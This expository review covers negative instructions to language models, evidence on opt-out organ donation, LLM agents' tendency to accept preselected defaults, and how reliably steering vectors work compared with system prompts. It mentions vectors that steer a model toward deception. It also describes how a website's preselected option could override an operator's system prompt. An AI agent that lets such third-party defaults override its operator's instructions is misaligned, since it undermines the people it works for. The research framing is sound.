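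A ban can also keep a word out of the text without removing the idea behind it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) gives the example of a kitchen description that leaves out knives but dwells on chopping and cutting boards. In the paper's experiment, explicit mentions of banned concepts fell to zero, but the text was still slightly closer in meaning to those concepts than text from prompts that never mentioned them (d = 0.23). This difference may come from mentioning the concept in the prompt rather than from banning it.

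### When prohibitions work

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using five forbidden words that would make it easy to guess. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 194 cards from the Italian version. One of them, Gemma 3 4B, avoided the forbidden words and their related forms in 34.0% of its descriptions when it hadn't seen the list, and in 91.2% when the list was in the prompt, even though naming the words might have made the model more likely to use them.

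Reasoning raised the share of GPT-OSS-20B's descriptions that followed the rules from 72.2% to 97.4%. The few remaining violations used related forms of the forbidden words, never the exact words listed. Reasoning does not explain why the same model showed almost no rebound in Mann and colleagues' experiment, because they measured the probability of the next word directly. They suggest the model's training or design may be responsible.

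Candussio and colleagues also tried a hard constraint, which set the probability of forbidden words to zero while the model wrote. No prompt can overcome this block, but it covers only the listed words. GPT-OSS-20B more often gave away the answer itself, which the instructions had not explicitly forbidden. With reasoning on, its overall success rate was between 87.1% and 92.3%, depending on how the block worked, compared with 97.4% for the prompt.

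The researchers also tested a form of steering on Gemma, leaving the forbidden words out of the prompt and pushing the model's activations away from directions associated with them. About 56% of the descriptions followed the rules, which was better than with no intervention but far worse than with a simple list of the words in the prompt. When another copy of Gemma tried to guess the answers, the right word was among its ten most likely guesses for 21.1% of the steered descriptions and 11.3% of the prompted ones. The steered descriptions may have been easier to guess partly because so many still contained forbidden words.

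## Opt-out organ donation

In an opt-out system, the law treats adults as organ donors after death unless they have objected, while in an opt-in system it does so only if they have agreed. Few people in most opt-out countries register an objection, so by the usual test this default holds extremely well. But researchers still disagree about whether opt-out leads to more transplants.

### The comparison that made opt-out famous

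In 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared consent rates in 11 European countries. The average was about 98% in the seven opt-out countries and about 15% in the four opt-in countries. They also asked 161 people online to imagine moving to a new state. Consent was nearly twice as common when donation was that state's default.

The chart counted people in opt-in countries as consenting if they had signed up, and people in opt-out countries if they had not objected, even if they had never heard of the law. It did not show donations or transplants. Johnson and Goldstein analysed donations separately and found a much smaller gap, with about 16% more deceased donors under opt-out. Many people remember only the chart. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, quotes the psychologist Dan Ariely describing the chart as evidence of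 "very different levels of organ donations".

### Families and hospitals

Most people who consent never become donors, because they do not die in circumstances that leave their organs usable. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6,793 people died in intensive care in the Netherlands in 2024, of whom 1,244 were potential donors. The country had 360 deceased donors that year.

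For an organ donation to happen, hospital staff have to recognise a potential donor, talk to the family and arrange the surgery. Spain adopted an opt-out law in 1979, but its donation rate did not start rising until ten years later. Researchers credit the rise to other changes, such as a network of transplant coordinators, according to *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024).

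Families often have the final say. In England, they can in practice override both registered and presumed consent. The law no longer makes them the decision-makers, but McLaughlin and Mays (2024) point out in *What Does the Evaluation of the Organ Donation (Deemed Consent) Act 2019* that staff still need them to supply the donor's medical history.

Molina-Pérez, Rodríguez-Arias and Delgado, in *Opt-out policies capacity to increase organ donors is limited*, worked out when the default makes a difference. The dead person and the family may each have agreed, refused or had no known preference, which gives nine combinations.

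| | Family in favour | Family against | Family's view unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceased agreed | Donation | Depends on whether the family has a veto | Donation |
| Deceased refused | No donation | No donation | No donation |
| Deceased's view unknown | Donation | No donation | Donation only under opt-out |

The two systems give the same result in eight of the nine. They differ only when nobody's preference is known, for example because staff cannot reach any relatives in time. In data from six European countries, this happened in 0% to 5% of cases where donation was possible.

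The analysis covers only the direct effect of the default and takes the family's view as given, although the law might influence it. A family might take opt-out to mean that donation is normal and agree more readily. But Dallacker and colleagues cite experiments in which people saw presumed consent as a weaker sign of someone's wishes than an active choice, which could make relatives more likely to refuse.

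### Why the studies disagree

Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, reviewed the evidence and favoured opt-out. They list 21 studies that found more consent, donation or transplants under opt-out, one that found a decrease and four that found no clear difference (one study appears in two of these groups). In the cross-country comparisons that used statistical controls and found a reliable difference, deceased donation was 13% to 57% higher in opt-out countries.

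In such comparisons, other national differences can look like effects of the law. *Does opt-out legislation crowd out living organ donations?* (Felder and Abbasi, 2025) uses a sample of 26 countries, in which ten of the 16 opt-out countries had Catholic majorities, compared with two of the ten opt-in countries. Researchers can adjust for religion or health spending, but not for differences they have not measured.

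Following the same country over time avoids many of these problems but creates others. One Austrian transplant centre recorded 119% more donations after the law changed in 1982, but the comparison period went back to 1965, when transplant medicine was far less developed. In one study of Chile, donations fell by 29% after the 2010 switch to opt-out, but the study covered only two years under the new law and did not account for existing trends.

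Dallacker and colleagues did account for trends. They studied Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, the only five of 39 opt-out countries with usable data from before and after a real change in practice. They modelled each country with its own starting level and yearly growth, and estimated a single shift in the odds of donation when the default changed. The odds grew by about 2.7% a year regardless of the law. The estimated effect of switching to opt-out was a 1.7% fall in the odds, with a 95% interval from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. They also found no sign that donations grew faster after the switch.

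*Does implementing opt-out solve the organ shortage problem?* uses another method, called synthetic control. For each country that switched, it combines several countries that did not into an artificial comparison country. The estimated effect in year t is

Y_t − (w_1·Y_1t + w_2·Y_2t + … + w_n·Y_nt),

where Y_t is the donation rate in the country that switched, Y_1t to Y_nt are the rates in the others, and the weights w make the combination resemble the first country before its law changed. With this method, the 2025 study found substantially higher donation rates in Argentina and Wales than they would have had without the reform.

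Both countries are also in Dallacker and colleagues' sample, so the choice of countries cannot fully explain the difference in results. One difference is that Dallacker and colleagues in effect compared donations with an extension of each country's own earlier trend, whereas synthetic control compares them with donations in other countries. If donations stalled in similar countries but kept growing steadily in Wales, synthetic control would show a gain and the trend model would show none.

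The other difference is averaging. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) compared six places that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 countries that kept opt-in. It subtracted the change in the opt-in countries from the change in each place that switched, adjusting for national income and road deaths. The figures below are donors per million people per year, and an asterisk marks estimates that differ reliably from zero.

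| Place | Date of switch | Deceased donors | Living donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | January 2005 | −0.67 | −3.83 |
| Argentina | December 2005 | +5.22* | −4.90 |
| Wales | December 2015 | +4.92* | −3.64 |
| England | May 2020 | −3.25* | −7.41* |
| Netherlands | July 2020 | +1.61 | −2.20* |
| Scotland | March 2021 | −0.56 | −5.55* |
| Average | | +1.21 | −4.59* |

Argentina and Wales gained deceased donors here too, but the average gain across countries was small and could be due to chance. A study of those two countries and a study of the average can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be correct.

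Even a real gain after a switch to opt-out might not come from the default. Jansen and colleagues, who work for the Dutch and British transplant services, say the new laws also brought investment and publicity. The evidence is consistent with modest gains in some countries, but not with gains close to the gap between 15% and 98%.

### A new register with nearly the same outcome

The Dutch law shows how much registered consent can differ from consent at the bedside. Under the law, all adults were told to register a choice, and those who did not reply were recorded as having "no objection". The earlier figures come from *Nearly half of Dutch population included in Donor Register*, by the national statistics office (CBS), and the later ones from Jansen and colleagues.

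| Entry in the register | Before the law | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 27% | 34% |
| No objection | – | 24% |
| Relatives or another person decide | 6% | 11% |
| No | 16% | 31% |
| Not registered | 51% | – |

The share of adults whose entry permits donation thus rose from 27% to 58%. But among potential donors who died in intensive care, the share with consent was 33.8% in 2017–2019 and 35.8% in 2022–2025, a difference that could be due to chance. (The paper's summary table has the two periods the wrong way round, as its yearly counts show.)

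Families refused in more than half of the "no objection" cases. The law also produced many more recorded refusals. Among potential donors with a known status, the share registered as "no" rose from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025, while the unregistered share fell from 52% to 6%. Under the old system, families could agree to donation if their relative was unregistered, but they cannot do so if their relative recorded a refusal.

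The consent rate among families rose from 42% in 2019 to 56% in 2025. However, doctors no longer ask many families whose relative had registered a refusal, so the rate now excludes many of the families most likely to refuse. The number of donors also rose, but Jansen and colleagues attribute this partly to donation after euthanasia and better ways of preserving organs.

A default can therefore change how many people are recorded as consenting without much changing how many donate. Zhu and Yuan found a similar gap in language models, which could usually state a rule they had just broken.

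In England, where registering is voluntary, the consent rate among families fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. The number of deceased donors fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,207 in 2025. A government-commissioned evaluation concluded that the law was unlikely to have caused the fall in consent. Public opinion of the health service also worsened sharply over this period.

### Fewer living donors

People can also donate a kidney or part of their liver while alive. Opt-out laws do not apply to these donations, but Güntürkün and colleagues found that they fell by 4.59 donors per million (95% interval 0.55 to 8.63), or 29%, after a switch. A deceased donor provides about 1.5 to 1.8 usable kidneys on average, so the extra 1.21 deceased donors would supply roughly two kidneys in place of more than four.

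Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that people donate less under opt-out because they think it has solved the shortage. To test this, they asked 1,721 Germans and Austrians to imagine a country with either an opt-in or an opt-out law, where either 15% or 85% of people were registered donors. Opt-out lowered people's willingness to donate to friends, acquaintances and distant relatives by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale when 85% were registered, but made no clear difference when 15% were. Willingness to donate to close family did not change in either case.

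A combined analysis of this experiment and two other studies estimated that the belief that there were enough organs accounted for more than half of the drop in willingness to donate to friends, acquaintances and distant relatives. A further experiment, with 1,225 people in Switzerland, gives weaker support. Telling people that opt-out would not end the shortage made them less likely to think there were enough organs, but had no clear effect on their willingness to donate.

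This belief also cannot explain a 29% fall on its own. Güntürkün and colleagues report that altruistic donations, the kind affected in their experiments, made up 10% of living kidney donations in the United Kingdom in 2019–2020 and 7% in the United States in 2021. Even if all of these had stopped, total living kidney donations would have fallen by only about a tenth.

Felder and Abbasi offer another explanation, in which relatives respond to the real supply of organs. In their model, someone donates to a relative if

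α·u − l ≥ p·α·u.

Here u is the patient's benefit from a transplant, α is how much the relative cares about that benefit (from 0 to 1), l is what the relative loses by donating, and p is the patient's chance of getting an organ from a deceased donor. If α·u is 10 and l is 6, the relative donates only when p is 0.4 or less. A larger supply of organs from deceased donors raises p, so fewer relatives donate.

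To estimate the size of this effect, Felder and Abbasi used deaths from accidents and violence, which increase the supply of organs but should have little direct effect on whether relatives volunteer. Across 22 countries, each additional kidney from a deceased donor was associated with 0.36 fewer from living donors. They therefore still expect opt-out to add a net 4.4 kidney transplants per million people in Switzerland. That forecast assumes 6.9 more kidneys per million from deceased donors, a figure taken from the difference between opt-in and opt-out countries, so it has the same weakness as other comparisons between those countries.

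The effect they propose is also too small to explain the 29% fall. Two extra kidneys from deceased donors would mean about 0.7 fewer living donors per million, but the estimated fall was 4.59. The pandemic may have contributed, since the only three places with individually reliable falls all switched to opt-out in 2020 or 2021. Güntürkün and colleagues still found a fall when they left out 2020 to 2023, but that analysis includes only Slovakia, Argentina and Wales. Some loss of living donors is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

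If the loss is real, the default changed behaviour it never targeted, as automatic enrolment did when it added to British workers' debt.

### The Dutch reaction

The Dutch lower house passed the opt-out bill by one vote in September 2016. It still needed the senate's approval and would not take effect for several years, but people began registering refusals immediately. The table combines reports from NL Times (*Thousands de-register as organ donor after new law*, 2016) and DutchNews.nl (*New Dutch organ donation drive results massive ‘no’ vote*, 2016, and *New organ donor law prompts flurry of ‘no donation’ registrations*, 2018).

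| Period | New registrations | Refusals among them | Existing entries changed to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two days around the lower-house vote, September 2016 | 23,000 | 19,000 | About 4,500 |
| Annual donor drive, October 2016 | 50,000 | 38,000 | – |
| After the final vote, February 2018 | 29,500 | 24,500 | Over 6,000 |

In earlier years, almost nine in ten people who signed the register had agreed to donate. *Choice architecture 2.0* (Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox, 2017) reports that refusals temporarily rose to roughly 40 times their previous monthly level in the month after the 2016 vote. It suggests that many people saw the bill as an attempt at coercion. Endorsement usually strengthens a default, but can weaken it if people distrust whoever set it.

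Psychologists call this kind of resistance reactance. When people feel that someone is restricting their freedom, they may do the opposite to regain control. Sunstein argued in 2017 that defaults rarely provoke reactance because they leave people free to choose. *Putting the public back in behavioral public policy* replies that reactance depends on whether people feel free. The 2018 article cites a laboratory study in which parents were more willing to have their children vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, under opt-in than under opt-out.

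Most of the new Dutch refusals are weak evidence of reactance. Under opt-in, people who did not want to donate could stay off the register. Opt-out gave them a reason to record a preference they may always have had. The same applies to the rise in registered objectors from 2.3 million to 4.3 million after the law took effect (DutchNews.nl, 2021).

Donors who withdrew their consent are much better evidence of reactance, because the law made no difference to anyone already registered as a donor. About 3.7 million people were registered as donors in February 2018. Even if all of the roughly 6,000 people who changed their entry to "no" had been donors, they would have made up less than 0.2% of that total. In England, only 4% of the population had opted out by January 2026, up from 2% before the law. On these figures, Sunstein seems right that strong reactance is rare, even in the case his critics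 cite most.

Reactance may matter more at the bedside, where one family's refusal prevents a donation. In 2025, a British working group advised staff to talk with grieving families about what their relative valued rather than bring up the opt-out law, partly because mentioning it might provoke resistance.

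## The same preselected option offered to people and to models

A language model can also be the one choosing whether to keep a default. Companies now sell agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. An agent booking a flight sees the same pre-ticked boxes as a human customer, so researchers can give both the same default and compare their choices.

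### A recommended basket

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, took a game that psychologists had already tested on people and rewrote it as text. The player chooses between baskets that contain different numbers of each prize. A table gives the value of each kind of prize but hides how many each basket holds. The player can reveal any of these numbers for 2 points each, then picks a basket. With two kinds of prize, the score is

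p_1·n_1 + p_2·n_2 − 2k,

where p_1 and p_2 are the values of the prizes, n_1 and n_2 are the numbers of them in the chosen basket, and k is how many numbers the player revealed.

In half of the games, the player could accept one particular basket before revealing anything. This default was always the basket with the most prizes, whatever they were worth. Suppose prize A is worth 25 points and prize B is worth 5. A basket with four of A and nine of B has 13 prizes, so it would be the default over a basket with six of A and five of B, which has 11 prizes but pays 175 points instead of 145. The instructions called the default "recommended" and explained that it paid the most if all prizes were equally valuable.

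People chose this basket in 51% of games without the offer and 88% with it. Without the offer, most of the models chose it about as often as people did, but with the offer they chose it more often than people. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose it in 94% of games with the offer, GPT-3.5 Turbo in 99%, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini in all of them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, at about 90%, were close to the human rate. All eight models are now old, and the newest, o3-mini, came out in January 2025.

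People accepted a bad default less often than most of the models did. They were also less likely to accept a good one, and they accepted both at about the same rate, so they were more cautious rather than better at spotting a bad offer. Gemini 1.5 Pro always declined the default at the start unless its prompt included examples of games people had played. It often picked the same basket later in the game, which is how it still reached about 90%.

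Accepting every default was a good strategy in this game. The models that did so averaged 179.5 points and people averaged 174.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The best possible strategy earns about 184. The models' high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement here, even if they accepted without checking.

### Newer models and the price of reasoning

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) reports a larger version of the study that added six newer models. GPT-5 mini took the default in 99% of games. The other five (GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) did not differ reliably from people.

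The result depended on how much the model reasoned before acting. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time. At a medium setting, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each took it less often than people did. This resembles the experiments in which preselection lost most of its influence when people spent longer deciding. But for GPT-5, medium reasoning cost over 100 times as much as minimal reasoning, so a company running thousands of agents has a reason to keep the setting low.

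Another version of the game suggested a basket at random, so it gives better evidence of poor judgement. People chose the suggested basket in 35% of games when the suggestion came at the start, and in 25% when it came after they had already made a choice. Most of the older models followed early suggestions more often than people did, and many followed late ones in 42% to 77% of games. People scored about as well with suggestions as without them, but most models scored lower than people. The strongest reasoning models again behaved much like people.

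### A number already filled in

The basket game used one wording for its default. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) varied the wording in two four-player games. In the extraction game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool, and each token is worth less the more the group takes. In the contribution game, each player pays between 0 and 30 units into a public account. If the payments total less than 60, everyone loses 90% of their private money.

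Seven models made a single choice in these games: four from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B. To set a default, the researchers added a line such as "Your extraction this round: 26", followed by one of four sentences. They used the probabilities that the models assigned to each answer to calculate the default's pull:

pull = P(number, with the default) − P(same number, without it).

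A pull of 0 means the default made no difference, and a pull of 1 means it took the number from impossible to certain.

| Sentence after the number | Pull, extraction | Pull, contribution |
|---|---|---|
| "pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want" | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another" | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "shown by default; select whatever number you prefer" | 0.42 | 0.15 |
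| "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number" | 0.70 | 0.32 |

The third sentence, which most stresses the freedom to choose, had the weakest pull in both games. But all four sentences allow the model to change the number, so permission alone cannot explain the difference. It may also matter that the third sentence describes the number only as "shown", while the second mentions keeping it.

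In the extraction game, 26 is a bad choice for the group and for a selfish player, but making it the default led several models to choose it. With the first sentence, GPT-5.1 gave 26 a probability of 0.98 and GPT-5.4 gave it 0.27. With the second, GPT-5.4's probability rose to 0.88. Llama 3.3 almost never chose 26 under any wording, but it nearly always accepted a more sensible default of 18, except with the third sentence.

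Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than the model, but their figures do not clearly support this. Within a single wording of the extraction game, the default's pull varied across models and default numbers with a standard deviation of about 0.4, more than the gap between the strongest and weakest wordings. In the contribution game, the default had no effect on Gemma under any wording. The safer conclusion is that a test with one wording is weak evidence of how a model will respond to another.

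The pull was also stronger when the default differed from the model's favourite number, averaging 0.58 in the extraction game compared with 0.25 when they matched. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because if a model already gives its favourite number a probability of 0.8, a default that matches it can add at most 0.2.

In an earlier experiment, people who played the extraction game without a default took an average of 14.4 tokens. A default of 11, close to the best amount for the group, moved their first-round average 44% of the way to 11, and a selfish default of 23 moved it 63% of the way to 23. The same defaults moved the models' average 110% of the way to 11, and so past it, and 59% of the way to 23. The cooperative default thus moved the models more than it moved people, but the selfish one did not. The effect on people faded over later rounds, whereas the models played only once.

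### Agents in an online shop

A default on a web page is closer to what an agent meets in practice. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) built a small online supermarket based on an experiment with people. Agents using six models had to buy one of two products in each of six categories. In one version, one product in each pair was already selected. In another, nothing was selected, but one product was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category.

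Each model made 600 shopping trips, half without reasoning and half with a high level of reasoning. Each product in a pair was preselected in half of the trips, so an agent that ignored the default would choose the preselected product 50% of the time, even if it strongly preferred one of the two.

| Model | Kept the default, no reasoning | Kept the default, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% |
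| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% |

Reasoning removed the default's effect on Gemini 3.5 Flash and hardly changed it for three of the others. Overall, the study estimates that reasoning lowered the share of agents choosing the default from 92% to 86%, but raised the share choosing the product with the satisfaction label from 96% to 98%. Halimeh and colleagues report that the default and the label both influenced the agents more than they had influenced people in the original experiment.

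In November 2026, largely the same team tested three decision models in the same shop (*Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026). A decision model gives a probability for each available option without generating text, which makes it much faster and cheaper than a language model. Each model made 200 trips to each version of the shop.

| Decision model | Kept the default | Chose the labelled product |
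|---|---|---|
| Jev (TypeSafe AI) | 99.9% | 82% |
| d1 (Liquid AI) | 99.4% | 96% |
| Decision-1 (Microsoft) | 97.5% | 75% |

Without a default or label, the three models chose the target product 47% to 49% of the time.

Agents are not always more easily influenced than people, though. *SusBench* (2025) exposed 29 people and five agents to the same manipulative web designs and found no reliable difference in how often the two groups avoided the designs (p = 0.18). With so few people, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

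### How far endorsement explains the pattern

People keep a default for three reasons: effort, attachment to the status quo, and endorsement, which means taking the default as advice. The first two do not obviously apply to a model, so endorsement is the remaining explanation. A model does not get tired, and it has no clear reason to feel that a preselected product is already its own.

Some of the results fit this explanation. In the basket game, the default was openly recommended. In the extraction game, the default had the least effect when the wording gave the least sign that anyone favoured the number. Llama accepted 18 but not 26, which is also what one would expect if it takes advice only when the advice is plausible.

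But if defaults worked only as endorsements, an explicit recommendation should work better than a silent default. The wording "the system suggests" had no stronger effect than "pre-filled" in the extraction game, and a weaker effect in the contribution game. All three decision models followed the silent default more often than the satisfaction label, as did two of the six language models when they did not reason. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the default 100% of the time and followed the label 97% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite kept the default 93% of the time and followed the label about 83% of the time, calculated from the study's coefficients. The label is an imperfect comparison because it reports the opinion of customers rather than that of the shop. Even so, endorsement alone is unlikely to explain why these models kept the default.

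A cleaner test would be to tell the model that the default was picked at random. A random choice implies no advice, so any remaining preference for the default would have to come from something else.

One possible explanation is that models have a counterpart to people's tendency to avoid effort. Declining the default in the basket game usually meant paying to reveal numbers, and changing a product in the shop took an extra click. A model trained to finish tasks efficiently may favour the shorter route without finding the longer one tiring. This would also fit the behaviour of the decision models, which choose one action at a time and may move on when a product is already selected.

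Models may also stick with a default out of something like ownership. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a language model tended to keep its earlier answer, but this bias almost disappeared when the researchers told it that another model had given the answer. The extraction game's default began with "Your extraction this round", which presents the number as the model's own choice. In the basket game, o3-mini followed random suggestions more often than people did at the start, but in only 7% of games after it had made a choice.

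The models may also have treated the default as an instruction. In the extraction and contribution games, the system prompt told them to abide by the instructions that followed, which included the default. Montero-Porras and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish this from other causes, such as anchoring, where a number influences a choice just by being mentioned.

### A preselected product and a system prompt

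A model that keeps almost every preselected product will not necessarily follow its system prompt. In the shop, the user had asked the agent to pick whichever products it preferred, so no instruction favoured one product over the other. The agents were more like employees who are unsure how much to save than like the tax filers who already had plans for their refund and ignored the default.

A website's default can also conflict with a system prompt. Suppose a travel company uses a system prompt to tell its agent to book the cheapest suitable room, and a hotel's website preselects a more expensive one. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the website has no authority over the agent, so the agent should change the selection. If it keeps the expensive room, the hotel's default has overridden the travel company's. A strong tendency to accept preselected options could therefore make system prompts less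 reliable.

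## How reliably steering vectors take hold and last

A steering vector may not produce the intended behaviour, its effect may not last, and it may damage the rest of the reply. It may therefore not work as a hard constraint, even though nobody can cancel it with words because it is not text. By contrast, a hotel's preselected room can override a travel company's system prompt because both reach the agent as text.

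### Inputs that move the wrong way

Researchers often test a vector on questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. They calculate the log odds of that answer for each question, average them at each of several steering strengths, and fit a straight line to the averages. The slope of the line is the vector's steerability. A slope of 0.5 means each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds by about 1.65. A slope of zero means the vector has no effect, and a negative slope means it has the opposite effect.

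Early tests of contrastive activation addition (CAA) gave good results, but mostly reported averages. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) also examined results for individual inputs. Steerability varied greatly between behaviours, and some behaviours did not respond at any layer or strength. Even where the average effect was positive, the vector had no effect on some inputs and shifted the model's behaviour in the wrong direction on others. Incidental biases explained part of the apparent success on individual inputs, and vectors often worked less well when the prompt changed.

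An average can hide such failures. Suppose a vector raises L by 2 on seven questions out of ten and lowers it by 1 on the other three. The average gain is 1.1, even though the vector moved three of the ten answers away from the behaviour the operator wanted. Such a vector might still be useful as a default, but it could not serve as a constraint.

### Agreement among the training examples

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined whether the examples used to make a steering vector explain why some vectors are unreliable. The thesis tested CAA on Llama 2 7B with 36 sets of two-answer questions about behaviour and personality. CAA takes the difference in activations between the two texts in each example pair, then averages these differences to make the steering vector. Vectors worked more reliably when the individual differences pointed in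 a similar direction to their average.

A toy example shows why this might matter. In a layer with two activations, suppose the pairs for one behaviour differ by (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the pairs for another differ by (2, 6) and (2, −6). Both sets of differences average to (2, 0), so the two behaviours get the same steering vector. That vector is a fair summary of the first behaviour's examples, but it leaves out most of what changed in each of the second behaviour's examples.

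Cosine similarity puts a number on this. It is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If d is the steering vector and d_i is the difference for pair i, then

agreement = the average over all pairs of (d · d_i) / (|d| · |d_i|).

This gives about 0.89 for the first behaviour and 0.32 for the second.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the finding to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They used one half of each dataset to make the vector and the other half to measure steerability. Besides agreement, they calculated a signal-to-noise ratio,

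SNR = |d|² / (V_1 + V_2),

where V_1 and V_2 are the total variances of the activations within the two groups of examples. Across the six models, the correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 for the signal-to-noise ratio and between 0.63 and 0.82 for agreement. Both correlations remained strong after adjustments for the dataset or the layer.

Braun suggests this pattern arises because some behaviours do not correspond to a single direction, in which case no amount of data would produce a reliable vector. Bhattarai and Alhanai offer a somewhat different explanation. They simulated activations with a true direction and found that how well the averaged vector recovered it was strongly correlated with the signal-to-noise ratio (rank correlation 0.91). On this view, a weak vector may just be a poor estimate, and better examples would help.

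Poor estimates are part of the problem. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately took about 90% of their examples from a single topic. The resulting vectors pointed largely towards that topic, and their average score fell by 46%. The paper's method also collects activations for many other concepts, then removes from the vector the directions in which those concepts vary more than the target does. With the same skewed examples, the filtered vectors' average score fell by only 12%.

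Bas and Novak's *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) appears to contradict these findings. They found almost no correlation (−0.05) between how far apart the two groups of examples were and how well the vector worked. But they measured only that distance, without comparing it to the variation within each group or checking whether the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions. In the toy example, the distance is the same for both behaviours. Bas and Novak also scored free text, whereas the studies that found a correlation used multiple-choice questions.

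An operator can therefore get a useful forecast of a vector's effect from its training examples before using it, at least for multiple-choice behaviour. The forecast relies on a correlation, and neither measure shows how the vector will affect the quality of ordinary prose.

### Personality traits and public figures

Whether a vector takes hold also depends on the kind of behaviour. Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting for 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts simply told the model who or what it was. An AI judge scored from 0 to 100 how strongly each answer showed the behaviour.

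| Type of behaviour | Steering vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for writing style were mixed. Steering worked for double spacing, but often did worse than a prompt for capital letters.

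Bas and Novak's explanation is that a vector can strengthen a general tendency but cannot supply knowledge. A model can sound more anxious on any subject, but to imitate Marie Curie it needs facts about radium and Paris. The model evidently has those facts, since the prompt worked so well on it, but a fixed addition at one layer seems unable to retrieve the right fact at the right moment. However, the study tried only layer 15 and made each vector from ten prompts and 20 questions, so a better vector might have narrowed the gap.

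Steering's small advantage for personality traits also came with less coherent and less relevant answers. Over all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones, and 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with about 80. Many steered answers showed the trait but did not address the question.

Xenos and colleagues made the comparison fairer by counting only settings that kept fluency and relevance above 85 out of 100. On personality traits, plain CAA tied with a prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, scored lower on Qwen3-8B (77.2 to 85.8) and scored higher on Gemma 2 9B (77.2 to 70.4). On specific subjects, such as fishing or islands, prompts were much better on all three models. Both studies show a split between tendencies and content, but steering has no consistent lead even on personality.

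### Twenty turns of conversation

Xenos and colleagues also ran one of the few direct comparisons of vectors and system prompts over a long conversation. They chose five subjects, including islands and negative art criticism, and held 30 conversations of 20 turns with Qwen3-8B for each method. The system prompt told the model to focus on working the subject into every reply. After the opening request, the user asked a fixed series of follow-up questions that did not mention the subject. An AI judge decided whether each reply contained the subject and whether the reply was at least somewhat fluent.

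The table compares the average for the first three turns with the average for the last three.

| Method | Contained the subject | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| CAA | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Filtered vector | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| No intervention | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |

CAA's effect on the subject was mediocre from the start but did not weaken, even as the text broke down into repetition. The system prompt produced fluent replies that increasingly left the subject out. These differences are visible in the other columns, but the last column alone wrongly makes CAA look like a default that fades faster than the prompt.

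The filtered vector's final figure was 80%, slightly higher than the prompt's 71%. These figures come from about 90 replies per method on only five subjects, so the gap amounts to roughly eight replies. Xenos and colleagues were also testing their own method, and they tuned its settings for each subject. They gave the system prompt only once, although Leins and colleagues found that reminders slow the loss of a persona.

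CAA's collapse may be partly due to how the researchers set the steering strength. They tuned every steering method on the first reply, and a strength that is tolerable for one reply may be too much for 20. A model stores intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them, and it uses those results when processing later tokens. If the operator steers every token, altered activations accumulate in that store. The steered text also stays in the context, and a phrase that has already appeared several times is more likely to appear again.

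Larger models show a milder version of the same pattern. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty in five-turn conversations and towards compassion in ten-turn ones. A constant vector maintained both traits to the end, but it produced more repetition than the two selective methods they tested, and replies in the longer conversations gradually became less coherent.

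### Fifty paragraphs, and a vector taken away

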